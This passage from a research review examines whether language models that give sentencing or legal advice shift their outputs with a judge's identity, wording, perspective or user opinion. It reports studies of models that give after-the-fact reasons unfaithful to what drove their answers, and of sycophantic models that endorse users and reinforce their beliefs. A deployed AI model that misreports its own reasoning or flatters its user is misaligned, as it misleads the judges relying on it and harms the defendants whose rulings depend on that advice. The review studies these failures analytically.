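Giving several judges the same case avoids nearly all these problems. Zambrano considers this impractical, but *Judges in the Lab* had 299 real judges from seven countries, including France, decide the same criminal appeal. Courts with panels routinely do something similar. Henrik Sigstad's research uses over 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026).

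### Adding the judge's name to the same model

Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, made a cleaner comparison using 13,937 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They trained a language model, Gemma 4, to predict whether the claimant would win, lose, partly win or get some other result. They then trained it again on the same cases with the judge's identity added to the prompt. Average F1 rose from 57.2% to 60.1%.

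The model and the cases were the same both times, so the gain comes from the identity or from chance variation in training. Sójka and colleagues trained each version only once, which makes chance hard to rule out. When they weighted the outcomes by how common they were, the gain was only 0.6 points. A design with a separate component for the judge scored higher, at 65.2%, but it changed other things too.

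They also replaced the real judge in every test case with 32 others in turn and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Predictions from the design with the separate component moved about two and a half times as far as those from a model that received the judge's identity in its prompt. This counterfactual test shows that the model uses the judge's identity. It does not show that the tribunal would have decided differently with another judge, since the identity may still stand for a region or a type of case. The facts again come from the final judgment, and the researchers warn that judges may unconsciously arrange them to support the decision.

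### Gender and seniority in the text

Rulings can contain traces of a judge's gender and age, though none of these models needed either as input. Font-Pomarol, Piga and colleagues (2024), in *Language and the use of law are predictive of judge gender*, studied about 98,000 Spanish decisions on homicide, housing and condominiums (disputes within apartment buildings). They treated the judge who drafted each decision as its author.

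Among 24 judges with at least 60 homicide decisions each, a classifier identified the correct judge 93% of the time from a decision's content words. This is partly because judges reuse their own text. Two decisions by the same judge shared 15 to 40 times as many ten-word sequences as two by different judges.

To test whether a classifier could identify a judge's gender from their decisions, Font-Pomarol and colleagues removed personal names and gendered words such as *magistrada*, the feminine form of "judge". They averaged each judge's decisions into a single profile and tested the classifier only on judges it had not seen, so it could not succeed by recognising individuals. The scores below give the probability that the classifier rates a random female judge as more likely to be a woman than a random male judge, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

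| Evidence used | Homicide | Condominiums | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, such as "the" or "of" | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Content words | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Legislation cited | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Seniority was harder to detect. It means whether the judge's first decision in the data came before 2003, so it is only a rough guide to age. Predictions from function words scored between 0.56 and 0.65. Predictions from cited legislation scored 0.60 in two fields but were no better than guessing in housing.

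Some of the gender signal may come from when and where women worked. Women wrote 3% of the homicide decisions in 2001 and 34% in 2018, and they wrote 1% of those from the Supreme Court but half of those from Madrid's court of appeal. The date, the court and similar details predicted gender about as well as cited legislation, or better. A decision that cites a recent law is more likely to have a female author because the decision itself is recent. Content words predicted gender better than those details in homicide and condominium cases, so date and court are unlikely to explain the whole signal. Ruiz (2025) found a more visible difference, in that women judges tended to write longer opinions and cite more sources.

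These traces matter because a text can contain clues to an attribute that nobody states. A model trained on signed or unsigned rulings could learn to associate a style with a group, and a decision aid that reads a judge's earlier drafts could pick up the same clues. Font-Pomarol and colleagues predicted the author's attributes, not the verdict, so their work doesn't show whether these clues would change a model's recommendations.

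### Individuals and groups

The Spanish classifier could identify a judge with high confidence but could often predict the judge's gender with only modest confidence. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found the same contrast when they trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of short texts and conversations by 2,614 people. One version received each rater's age, gender, race and education, and another received only an ID number.

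A rater's ID number and demographic attributes each helped the model predict how a rater seen in training would judge a new text, but the ID number helped much more, and adding the attributes to it did not help further. For raters the model had never seen, the attributes made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the attributes had helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits was unique. The model had used a combination such as "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" as another ID number, and had learned little about Hispanic women or people in their forties.

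The raters were not judges, but the same thing could easily happen in a court with few judges. If the court has only one woman over sixty, a model trained with judges' ages and genders can learn her habits and treat them as typical of older women. Asked to decide as an older woman, it would then imitate that one judge.

A judge's habits may have nothing to do with her age or gender. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, found that US appeals judges who used more gender-stereotyped language voted more conservatively in gender-related cases, even after the researchers accounted for the judges' characteristics. Two judges of the same age and gender can therefore differ in ways that affect their votes, so a model of one would be a poor guide to the other.

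Zambrano's data do not include the judges' age, gender or religion, so his models cannot show whether any pattern is common to a group of judges. To test this, a researcher would have to train one model on many women's rulings and another on many men's, then test both on comparable cases decided by women whose rulings were not used to train either model. Thirteen judges across eleven courts would be too few for this test even if the data included those attributes.

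## What a changed decision does and does not prove

Hu and colleagues showed that chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the effects in their experiment, but not why a model gives a different prison term when the file calls the presiding judge a Muslim. The model may have learned from judgments how Muslim judges sentence, or it may be applying a stereotype about them. It may treat any fact in a case file as relevant. Or the added words may change the prison term regardless of what they mean. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, but only the first would mean that it imitates real judges.

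### A pattern learned from judgments

If models learned these effects from court judgments, the effects should be strongest for attributes that judgments reveal. Chinese judgments include the judge's name, which often suggests gender and sometimes ethnicity. They do not normally state the judge's religion, sexual orientation or savings. Yet only five of the 12 models in the JudiFair tables responded to a female judge, while nine responded to a homosexual judge and nine to a judge without savings.

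A model could still learn a real pattern indirectly. Its training text may include newspaper profiles of judges, or research on how male and female judges sentence. A model may also associate a Muslim judge with the regions where most Chinese Muslims live. If courts there do sentence differently, the model would be attributing a real regional difference to the judge's religion. Economists avoid the same confusion in court records by using cases that were randomly assigned to judges.

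A comparison with those records would also be the most direct test. Without such records, researchers could train two copies of an open model on the same judgments, one with the judges' names and one without. If only the copy trained with names showed a gender gap, the gap would have come from the judgments.

### A stereotype about such judges

Three models gave longer sentences when acting as a Muslim judge than when acting as an atheist one, and two gave shorter sentences. This counts against a single shared stereotype, which should have moved most models in the same direction. Models learn from much of the same text, so they should pick up many of the same stereotypes, but one could still associate Muslim judges with strictness and another with mercy.

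This reply can explain any result after the fact, so to test it, researchers would have to identify each model's stereotype in advance. They could ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it expects a Muslim or an atheist judge to sentence more harshly, and then check whether the model's own sentencing differs in the same direction. A mismatch would weaken the explanation without refuting it, because GPT-4o could describe how Fuller's fictional judges would disagree and still not decide as they would. Researchers could also imply the attribute without naming it. If the model is reacting to a stereotype of Muslim judges, "Presiding judge is on leave for Eid next week" should have much the same effect as "Presiding judge is a Muslim".

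Models can also differ in the direction of a bias that researchers have measured in people. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, had models sentence a doctor or a receptionist for stealing from patients. In the human study she used for comparison, the defendant with the more prestigious job received about eight months more. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about three months less. The model figures are averages of about ten runs on a single story, so the smaller difference may be due to chance.

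A stereotype is a better explanation where all the models that responded changed their answers in the same direction, as with judges who were non-binary or from an ethnic minority. It also seems to fit the judge's age, since ten of the eleven models that responded to age gave longer sentences when the judge was older. But anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, could also explain this. Age is the only one of the judge's attributes given as a number, and the model has to answer with a number. Liu cites an experiment in which the roll of rigged dice affected the sentences people gave.

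The prosecutor's age offers a partial check on whether anchoring, in which a larger number in the file leads to a longer sentence, explains the effect of the judge's age. Five of the 12 models responded to the prosecutor's age, and all five gave longer sentences when the prosecutor was older. Llama 3.1 8B responded twice as strongly to the prosecutor's age as to the judge's. Older prosecutors may have a reputation for winning long sentences, but anchoring would explain both results more simply. Researchers could test this by giving the year of birth instead of the age. A judge born in 1969 is older than one born in 1996, but 1969 is the smaller number, so anchoring would no longer make the older judge look harsher.

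### A fact that seems to matter

Writers seldom mention irrelevant facts, and readers rely on this. The philosopher Paul Grice treated relevance as one of the rules of cooperative conversation. If a case report says that the judge is a Muslim, a reader will wonder why. A model trained on human writing may likewise treat such a detail as relevant. JudiFair's prompt states that sentencing factors missing from the file do not exist, which could suggest that whatever the file does mention counts.

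Every version of the file states the judge's religion, so under this explanation the effects of "Muslim" and "atheist" might cancel out if both seemed equally significant. But most people in China report no religion, so "atheist" adds little information, while "Muslim" stands out. The model could then give "Muslim" more weight without consistently favoring one outcome, which would produce effects in different directions, as the models showed for religion.

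*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors? (2026)* added irrelevant positive, neutral or negative text to short scenarios and measured how much the probability of each moral verdict changed. For neutral text, the average change ranged from about 11% to 38%, depending on the model and the verdict. In Gemma 3 4B, neutral text affected the verdict "acceptable" more than positive or negative text did. These averages don't include the direction of the change, so they don't measure bias, but they make it unsafe to assume that neutral text has no effect.

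*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports a related experiment in which models approved or refused requests under written rules, with similar past cases shown alongside. In four of seven models, decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes of those cases. Even without the outcomes, the facts of the past cases changed the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models. Past cases are more plausibly relevant to a decision than a judge's religion, so the models may have had better reason to use them.

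The experiment also shows a weakness in testing the model by telling it that the judge's religion is irrelevant and checking whether the effect disappears. Neither of two instructions removed the influence of past outcomes in DeepSeek. If the effect of the judge's religion survived such an instruction, the model might have failed to follow it. A better test would make the mention of religion look routine. The file could begin with a standard form that lists the courtroom, the clerk and the judge's religion, with a note that every file includes the same form. The model would still see the judge's religion, but including it would no longer suggest that it mattered to this case.

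### A change of wording

A model's legal decision can change when the question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave five open-weight models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated the right to private and family life. Rewording the question in this way changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of each model's verdicts. These figures are rough, because each model judged only 30 cases and changed only four to seven verdicts.

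Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found much more instability. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes in nine versions each, such as whether a trampoline installer was covered for "landscaping". Models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs. Several versions used negation, which is hard even for people, as in "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered". Even without the four versions whose answers most often differed from the rest, the other five answers agreed in only a third of pairs.

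Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond text prediction and instruction following, and the strongest of them answered more consistently. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes. Newer models seem even more consistent. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded ethically difficult medical cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fewer than 9% of decisions changed. About 3% changed when the models received identical cases again, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Decisions changed much more often when the experimenters reversed what the patient wanted.

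Wording may still matter in court cases. The medical models chose between treatments, while a JudiFair model can answer with any number of months, so a small disturbance can change its answer in many more ways. However, the best current models may react less to incidental wording than the models Hu and colleagues tested.

The 3% figure matters because a model can change its answer when asked the same question again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners for the same dispute, even at temperature 0. If 15% of verdicts change after rewording and 10% change on repetition, most of the 15% may have nothing to do with the rewording. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this in 25 models that grade answers by comparing each model's agreement across different wordings with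 its agreement when the same wording is repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four grading tasks, by 0.181 on one and by no more than 0.057 on the others.

Individual decisions can also change without moving the average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models choices such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. Rewording 262 such prompts caused no reliable shift in how often the models put the living creature first. Some choices may still have changed, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out.

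Averaging over about 1,100 documents only partly protects JudiFair's measure of bias, because Hu and colleagues used the same sentence about the judge in every document. If the phrase "is a Muslim" happens to raise a model's numbers for some accidental reason, it can do so in all of them. Adding more documents would make the average more precise but would not remove this effect.

A simple formula shows the problem. If researchers use *k* phrasings for each value and *n* documents, the uncertainty in the gap between two values is roughly

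variance = 2σ*w*² / *k* + σ*d*² / *n*

Here σ*w* is how much the average sentence varies between phrasings with the same meaning, and σ*d* is how much the gap varies between documents. JudiFair has about 1,100 documents (*n*) but only one phrasing (*k* = 1). If σ*w* were 2%, wording alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.8%, even with an unlimited number of documents. That is as large as many of the effects in the JudiFair tables. With eight phrasings, the gap from wording would fall to 1%. For these prison terms, σ*w* is unknown, and the reported significance tests do not include it.

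The remedy is a control that changes the wording but keeps the meaning. *LexFlip* (2026), a test of whether automatic measures detect changes in legal meaning, recommends such a control but acknowledges that it lacks one. Counting changed words is no substitute, because even a one-word edit can change the legal meaning. In one of *LexFlip*'s edits, replacing the French *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") turns a duty into an option.

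Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Hu and colleagues also varied the defendant's savings, and they list effects of both the defendant's and the judge's savings for six models. In five of them, having no savings shortened the sentence when it described the defendant and lengthened it when it described the judge. LFM 7B did the reverse. If the words "no savings" had an automatic effect on the sentence length, it should have been the same in both places, but these models' answers depended on whom the words described.

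### Who is the presiding judge?

When the sentence describes the judge, however, the model may treat it as a description of itself or of someone else. The prompt includes "You are now a judge", while the file refers to the "presiding judge" in the third person. If the model treats the two as the same judge, the sentence works like an assigned identity.

The model could also take the presiding judge to be a colleague. Chinese courts hear many cases in panels with only one presiding judge, so being "a judge" doesn't necessarily make the model the presiding one. Or the model may predict what the presiding judge would decide, without taking on the role. A changed sentence would mean something different under each reading, and we can't tell from the number of months which one the model used.

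A difference in wording makes the attributes harder to compare. For most attributes the inserted sentence begins with "Presiding judge", but for wealth it is "Judge has no savings." A model might more readily apply the wealth sentence to itself, since the prompt has just called it a judge. That sentence produced the largest single effect in the experiment, in LFM 7B, and the missing "Presiding" may explain part of it.

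Perspective can affect other decisions considerably. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the perspective of a story changed at least 21% of four models' moral verdicts. Edits designed to push the verdict in either direction changed 9% to 12%. Changing the perspective may require more rewriting, which could explain part of the difference.

Researchers could easily resolve the ambiguity in JudiFair by adding two unambiguous versions of the sentence, such as "You are the presiding judge, and you are a Muslim" and "The presiding judge is a colleague of yours and a Muslim." If the original sentence produced the same changes in each case as the first version, the model would probably be treating it as a description of itself.

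### What one change at a time leaves out

Hu and colleagues change one label at a time, which isolates each label's effect but leaves combinations untested. The judge's religion appears in one set of files and the defendant's in another, so no pair of files shows what happens when a Muslim judge tries a Muslim defendant. Detecting an in-group effect requires varying both labels together, because opposite effects on two groups of defendants can cancel out in the average, as in the invented court with male and female judges. For religion, JudiFair cannot supply even that average, because the files that give the judge's religion omit the defendant's and the model cannot tell whether the two match.

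Hu and colleagues might be able to use their existing outputs to partly check for an in-group effect of gender. Chinese judgments usually record the defendant's gender, so they could calculate the effect of a female judge separately for male and female defendants. Any difference would be hard to interpret because men and women commit different crimes. If a model responded to the judge's gender in theft cases but not in assaults, for example, the result would look like an in-group effect.

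### Can the model's own reasons settle it?

Even if JudiFair had let the models explain the sentences they gave, their explanations might not have shown whether the judge's religion affected those sentences. A model may cite a fact that made no difference, as Claude did when it mentioned jurors' education, which had no effect on its ratings. A model may also leave out a fact that did influence its answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. Sadhu and colleagues cite more recent work by Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) in which even frontier models justified their answers after the fact.

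Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a model's decision depends on the legal authority it supposedly rests on, the kind of reason that matters most in law. In their example, prison staff read a detained man's private medical letters without his consent. The researchers ask whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life, and then whether it violates Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. Although the facts stay the same, a model that actually applies the article it names should often reach different verdicts.

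In the experiments that required models to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers, but their verdicts depended on it much less reliably. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, changing the article changed the verdict in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model. The rate for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was 40%.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differ. A set of questions about confidentiality agreements had 12 such cases for each model, and the models changed their answers in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. Some of the unchanged answers may simply be mistakes, because the models answered only 57.7% to 76.7% of the full set correctly. The experiment does not prove that the stated reasons played no part in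 the answers, but an answer can name the correct law and give little indication of whether that law determined the result.

Looking inside the model does not fully solve the problem either. Before a model finishes writing, researchers can estimate from its internal activity which answer it is heading towards. Sadhu and colleagues cite Wenkai Li and colleagues (2026), who compared such estimates with the answers in the written reasoning of nine models and found that the two matched at only 61.9% of steps.

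Written reasons remain useful for forming hypotheses. If a model writes "as a Muslim judge, I must consider mercy", it has probably treated the statement about the judge's religion as a description of itself, and its explanation contains a stereotype that researchers can test. They would still need to change the statement and check whether the model imposes a different sentence. They would also need to run the cases without asking for explanations, because writing reasons may alter the sentence imposed.

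### Eighteen prompts per case

A better experiment would vary three things in every combination. A statement would describe the judge as Muslim, as atheist or in neutral terms, such as having an office on the second floor. The defendant would be either Muslim or atheist. The statement about the judge would appear in the case file, in the model's assigned identity or in a profile of the user. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 prompts per case, or 9,000 for 500 cases, about a twentieth of the number of files in JudiFair.

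The three places require slightly different wording, for example "Presiding judge is a Muslim", "You are a judge and a Muslim" and "The user is a judge and a Muslim". Researchers should therefore compare the Muslim and atheist versions within each place first, and only then compare the gaps between places. Let *Y*(*j*, *d*) be the average sentence in one place, with *j* for the judge's religion and *d* for the defendant's, and M and A for Muslim and atheist. The two main quantities are

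judge effect = ½[*Y*(M, M) − *Y*(A, M)] + ½[*Y*(M, A) − *Y*(A, A)]

in-group effect = [*Y*(M, M) − *Y*(A, M)] − [*Y*(M, A) − *Y*(A, A)]

Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Muslim versus atheist judge | Neutral sentence | Defendant's religion | Place of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pattern | Gap matches court records | Little effect | In-group effect only if courts show one | Clearest in the assigned identity |
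| Stereotype | Gap matches what the model expects of such judges | Little effect | May favour defendants of the judge's religion | Same direction in the file and the identity |
| Seems relevant | Gap in no particular direction | Some effect, but smaller than religion's | A match may seem significant | Largest in the case file |
| Wording | Gap changes when the phrasing does | Effect as large as religion's | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |

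The neutral sentence also states a fact, so a model might treat the second floor as relevant too. Detecting this effect requires a version with no statement about the judge. If the rest of the prompt is the same in all three places, this version adds only two prompts per case, one for each defendant, and brings the total to 10,000.

Researchers could vary the wording without adding prompts by writing five versions of each statement and using each version in 100 of the 500 cases, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. They should also run every prompt at least twice to measure how often the model's decision changes when the prompt stays the same. Two runs per prompt would double the total to 20,000.

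Where the prompt states the age, gender or religion also bears on the ambiguity in JudiFair. If the sentences the model hands down rise and fall in the same cases whether the fact is in the case file or in the model's assigned identity, the model is probably treating the presiding judge as itself. If only the assigned identity has an effect, the model may be ignoring the same fact when it describes someone else. An effect from the user profile would suggest that the model adjusts its answer to the person asking.

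The experiment alone cannot distinguish a learned pattern from a stereotype, since both predict a stable gap between Muslim and atheist judges. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run it where good court records exist. India is the best candidate, but the experiment there would use Hindu judges and defendants instead of atheist ones and measure acquittals instead of prison terms. Acquittal rates of Muslim and non-Muslim judges in India differ by only about 0.7 percentage points, and defendants who share the judge's religion are acquitted about as often as those who don't. A model that had learned the real pattern should therefore show almost no effect.

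Five hundred cases would be enough to detect a large stereotype but not to confirm a gap of 0.7 percentage points. If 15% of individual verdicts differ between two versions of a prompt, the gap between the versions' overall verdict rates has a margin of error of about 3.4 points in either direction. A ten-point gap would be well outside that margin. Measuring a 0.7-point gap to within half a point would take about 23,000 cases.

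## When the judge is the user: evidence on AI advice in practice

JudiFair used fictional judges. When a real judge consults an AI system, the judge's identity can affect the ruling through the system only if the system has information about the judge, that information changes its advice, and the judge follows the advice. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly in separate experiments.

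### How many judges use AI, and for what

The most careful figures come from a December 2025 survey of US federal judges, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied (22.3%). About 62% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

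If the judges who replied were typical, the 62% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 390 who did not reply are a bigger source of uncertainty. The share of AI users in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of them used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but judges who dislike AI, or who would rather not admit to using it, may well have ignored the email.

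The answers also depended on the question. When Jaitley and colleagues asked what judges used AI for, 51% of the 110 who answered chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 judges who had just reported using one of the tools. Most of the 15 used the tools rarely or monthly, so they may not have thought it worth mentioning. The table shows some of the uses that judges selected.

| Use | Judges | Share |
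|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 8 | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Very few of these judges ask a model for anything like the prison terms in JudiFair. Legal research can still shape a decision, because a judge is unlikely to rely on a precedent that did not turn up in the search.

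The person using the AI is often someone other than the judge. Nearly 40% of the judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. One judge used no AI tools but had a spouse who did and passed on the findings. In such cases, a system that adapts to its user would adapt to the law clerk or the spouse, whose age, gender and religion may differ from the judge's.

The National Center for State Courts and its partners interviewed 13 state and federal judges in late 2025 for *Judicial use of generative AI*. All were early adopters, so the interviews cannot show how common any practice is. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the judges found AI most useful for administrative work such as drafting speeches, though some also had it summarize long filings. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges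 Say* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Florida told a conference he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

About half of Brazil's judges and court staff had used generative AI by 2024, according to a National Council of Justice survey described by the law firm Justen, Pereira, Oliveira & Talamini (2026). *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that judges' use has risen sharply and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it. Outside researchers therefore can't tell from published rulings which ones a model helped to write. The courts can identify these rulings from their own logs, because Brazilian rules require their systems to record generative AI use automatically, as *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) explains.

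### Systems that courts run themselves

Brazilian courts have also built their own tools. CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 157 projects, of which 92 were in regular use and 38 were being piloted. Most do not write legal arguments. The Supreme Court's MarIA is an exception, though Itabira Online reports that at first it only summarized votes and case reports and suggested responses to one type of petition.

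In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) call China arguably the most advanced user of AI in adjudication. Its Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, Faxin, in November 2024 (Sprick 2026, *AI for China's Courts*). A few months earlier, the courts of Shenzhen, a city of about 17 million people, had begun using a system based on language models. The system can analyze the facts and issues in a case, find similar judgments and write the reasoning for a new one. Within months, the courts had used it in 95% of their civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

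Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 the year before, and that dozens of other cities are to receive the AI system. The figures come from the court that built the system. Because they compare one year with another, they also include the effect of anything else that changed, such as the mix of cases.

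Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied how Shenzhen's judges worked with a model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this sequence to last however good the technology becomes, because the judge remains accountable for the ruling.

Liu and Li also warn that a judge who has reached a decision and then reads a model's fluent argument for it may become more confident, even if the decision was wrong. If the judge's religion had influenced the decision, the model would supply reasons for it without knowing the judge's religion. Liu and Li tested their theory in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence.

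However, a judge may not decide the case before using the system. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes a judge who, after a hearing about a property company's duty to keep people safe, generated over 70% of the draft judgment with one click. She called its reasoning and outcome "highly satisfactory". She would have had little reason to praise the outcome if she had supplied it herself, so the system may have proposed it. If it did, its proposal could have varied with any information it had about her.

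### What a system can find out about the judge

A court system normally requires users to log in, and a name may be enough to suggest gender and religion, as it was in Ash and colleagues' study of India. Shenzhen's system records the whole process so that the court can hold judges accountable. It therefore presumably records which judge is using it, but it does not have to pass that information to the part that writes drafts.

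Saved memory can give a commercial chatbot more information about a judge by carrying details from one conversation into later ones. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 28.6% of judges had used ChatGPT for work, though only 4.5% did so weekly and none daily. About 38% used some AI tool daily or weekly outside work, and judges who used AI privately were more likely to use it professionally. If a judge uses one account for both, details about family, health and religious holidays could carry over into a conversation about bail. The most popular tool at work was Westlaw's AI search, a legal research service that has less need to collect such details.

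A judge's earlier drafts can also give a model clues about the judge. A judge writing in Judicature, a journal for the legal profession, describes testing AI tools on tasks that included reviewing his chambers' work. But writing style was only a modest clue to gender in the Spanish rulings studied by Font-Pomarol and colleagues, so a model that relied on it would often mistake a woman for a man.

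The phrasing of a question can reveal the answer the judge expects, which is more useful to the system than the judge's age or gender. "Find authority for refusing bail" and "Is there a case for bail here?" could come from judges of any background, but the first invites a one-sided answer. Xie, He and colleagues, in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, suggest that judges who have absorbed public anger about a case might phrase their prompts more emotionally or prefer outputs that match their mood, but they did not test this on judges.

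### Changes of tone

If a system has information about the judge using it, its advice could change in tone, for example with a warmer greeting, or in substance. A substantive change alters the recommended outcome, the length of a criminal sentence, the amount of an award or the law the advice relies on.

The most detailed evidence on tone concerns persuasive writing. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. They sent each request twice, changing only the recipient's gender. In one pair, the models had to persuade a "female" or "male" coworker to swap lunch shifts. In another, they had to write an argument for a female or male audience in favor of lowering the voting age to 16.

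A further model, GPT-4o, then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features, such as politeness, directness and appeals to emotion. It scored the difference from −3 to 3. Models that grade texts may favor whichever comes first, so Pauli and colleagues had it score each pair in both orders. The gap for one feature is then

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ ½(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *a*ᵢ is the score when the text for the woman comes first, and *b*ᵢ is the score when it comes second. If GPT-4o always adds one point to the first text, that point appears in both *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, so the subtraction removes it. A positive *D* means that texts for women show more of the feature.

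All 13 models followed gender stereotypes. Texts for women were generally more polite, affectionate and emotional, while those for men were more direct and relied more on logic. For example, when inviting a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 wrote about careers and a challenge for a brother, but fun and quality time for a sister. Pauli and colleagues found much the same pattern when GPT-5 mini replied in 15 languages other than English.

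Most of the differences were small. For the personal messages, the largest total gap for any model was only about 4 points across all 19 features, or roughly 0.2 points per feature on a scale that runs to 3. GPT-4o's own stereotypes could also have affected its scores, since a text that opens with "Hey bro" reveals whom it is for. Pauli and colleagues planned for such problems by comparing GPT-4o's scores with human perception and with other methods.

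The experiment could hardly have detected a change in the recommendation, because each request fixed the position the text had to argue for, and both versions supported votes at 16. It also varied the recipient rather than the user. A judge who asks for a memo is both user and recipient, so a system that knows she is a woman might write to her as these models wrote to women, although nobody in this experiment was asking for advice.

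Tone and substance are also harder to separate in law than in a message about lunch shifts. Suppose two judges ask a model whether to evict a tenant, and it advises both to refuse. One memo relies on precedent and the other on the tenant's sick child. The second judge has less law to cite, and the ruling may be easier to reverse on appeal. An experiment on judicial memos should therefore compare the authorities and facts cited as well as the conclusions.

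### Changes of substance

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether signs of identity in a user's writing affect answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. They found that signs of race, gender and age all did. On factual questions with a political side, the models were more likely to shift towards a conservative view for older users and a liberal one for younger users.

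That result comes closest to the concern about judges because the prompt didn't ask the model to play a role, but the users were members of the public. A judge's question usually contains more legal detail, which could make the model rely less on what it infers about the person asking. The extra detail might also make no difference. In JudiFair, the models were given the facts of a criminal case, and a sentence about the judge still affected their answers.

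Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI found less cause for concern in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They compared ChatGPT's replies to users whose names, stored in its memory, suggested different genders or races. Harmful stereotypes accounted for under 1% of the differences between replies. However, they assessed whether differences reflected harmful stereotypes, and advice to a judge could be unfair without doing so. For example, a recommended sentence that was three months longer because of the judge's gender would be unfair to the defendant even if it expressed no stereotype.

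A user's opinions may affect a model more than the user's identity does. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

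Lawsuits differ from quarrels between friends, and judges are trained to hear both sides. Still, Liu and Li worried that in Shenzhen a model could strengthen a judge's existing belief, and sycophancy would make this more likely. Sycophancy could also be mistaken for an effect of the judge's age. If older judges in some court favored longer sentences and said so in their prompts, a sycophantic model would recommend longer sentences to them. Its advice would differ by age even if it had no information about the judges' ages. To separate the effects of age and opinion, researchers would have to vary the judge's stated age and stated opinion independently.

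A model's legal answers can change when the prompt contains information that should not affect them. Xie and colleagues had five models set the compensation in 10,000 Chinese labor disputes, first under instructions to follow labor law strictly and then with statistics on public opinion from the video platform Douyin. The average award rose from 1.40 to 1.48 times what the real court had ordered for DeepSeek V2.5, and from 1.85 to 3.87 times for farui-plus.

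A few cases with tiny real awards may have inflated these averages, since even a modest sum is a large multiple of a tiny award. The opinion data also replaced the original judicial context in the prompt, so the awards may have grown because that context was missing. A cleaner test would keep the context and add the data. Even that test would measure only how the public's views affect the model, and the judge's own views might have a larger or smaller effect.

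### How judges respond to a score

Advice that varies with the judge matters only if judges act on it. The best field evidence predates language models and concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date.

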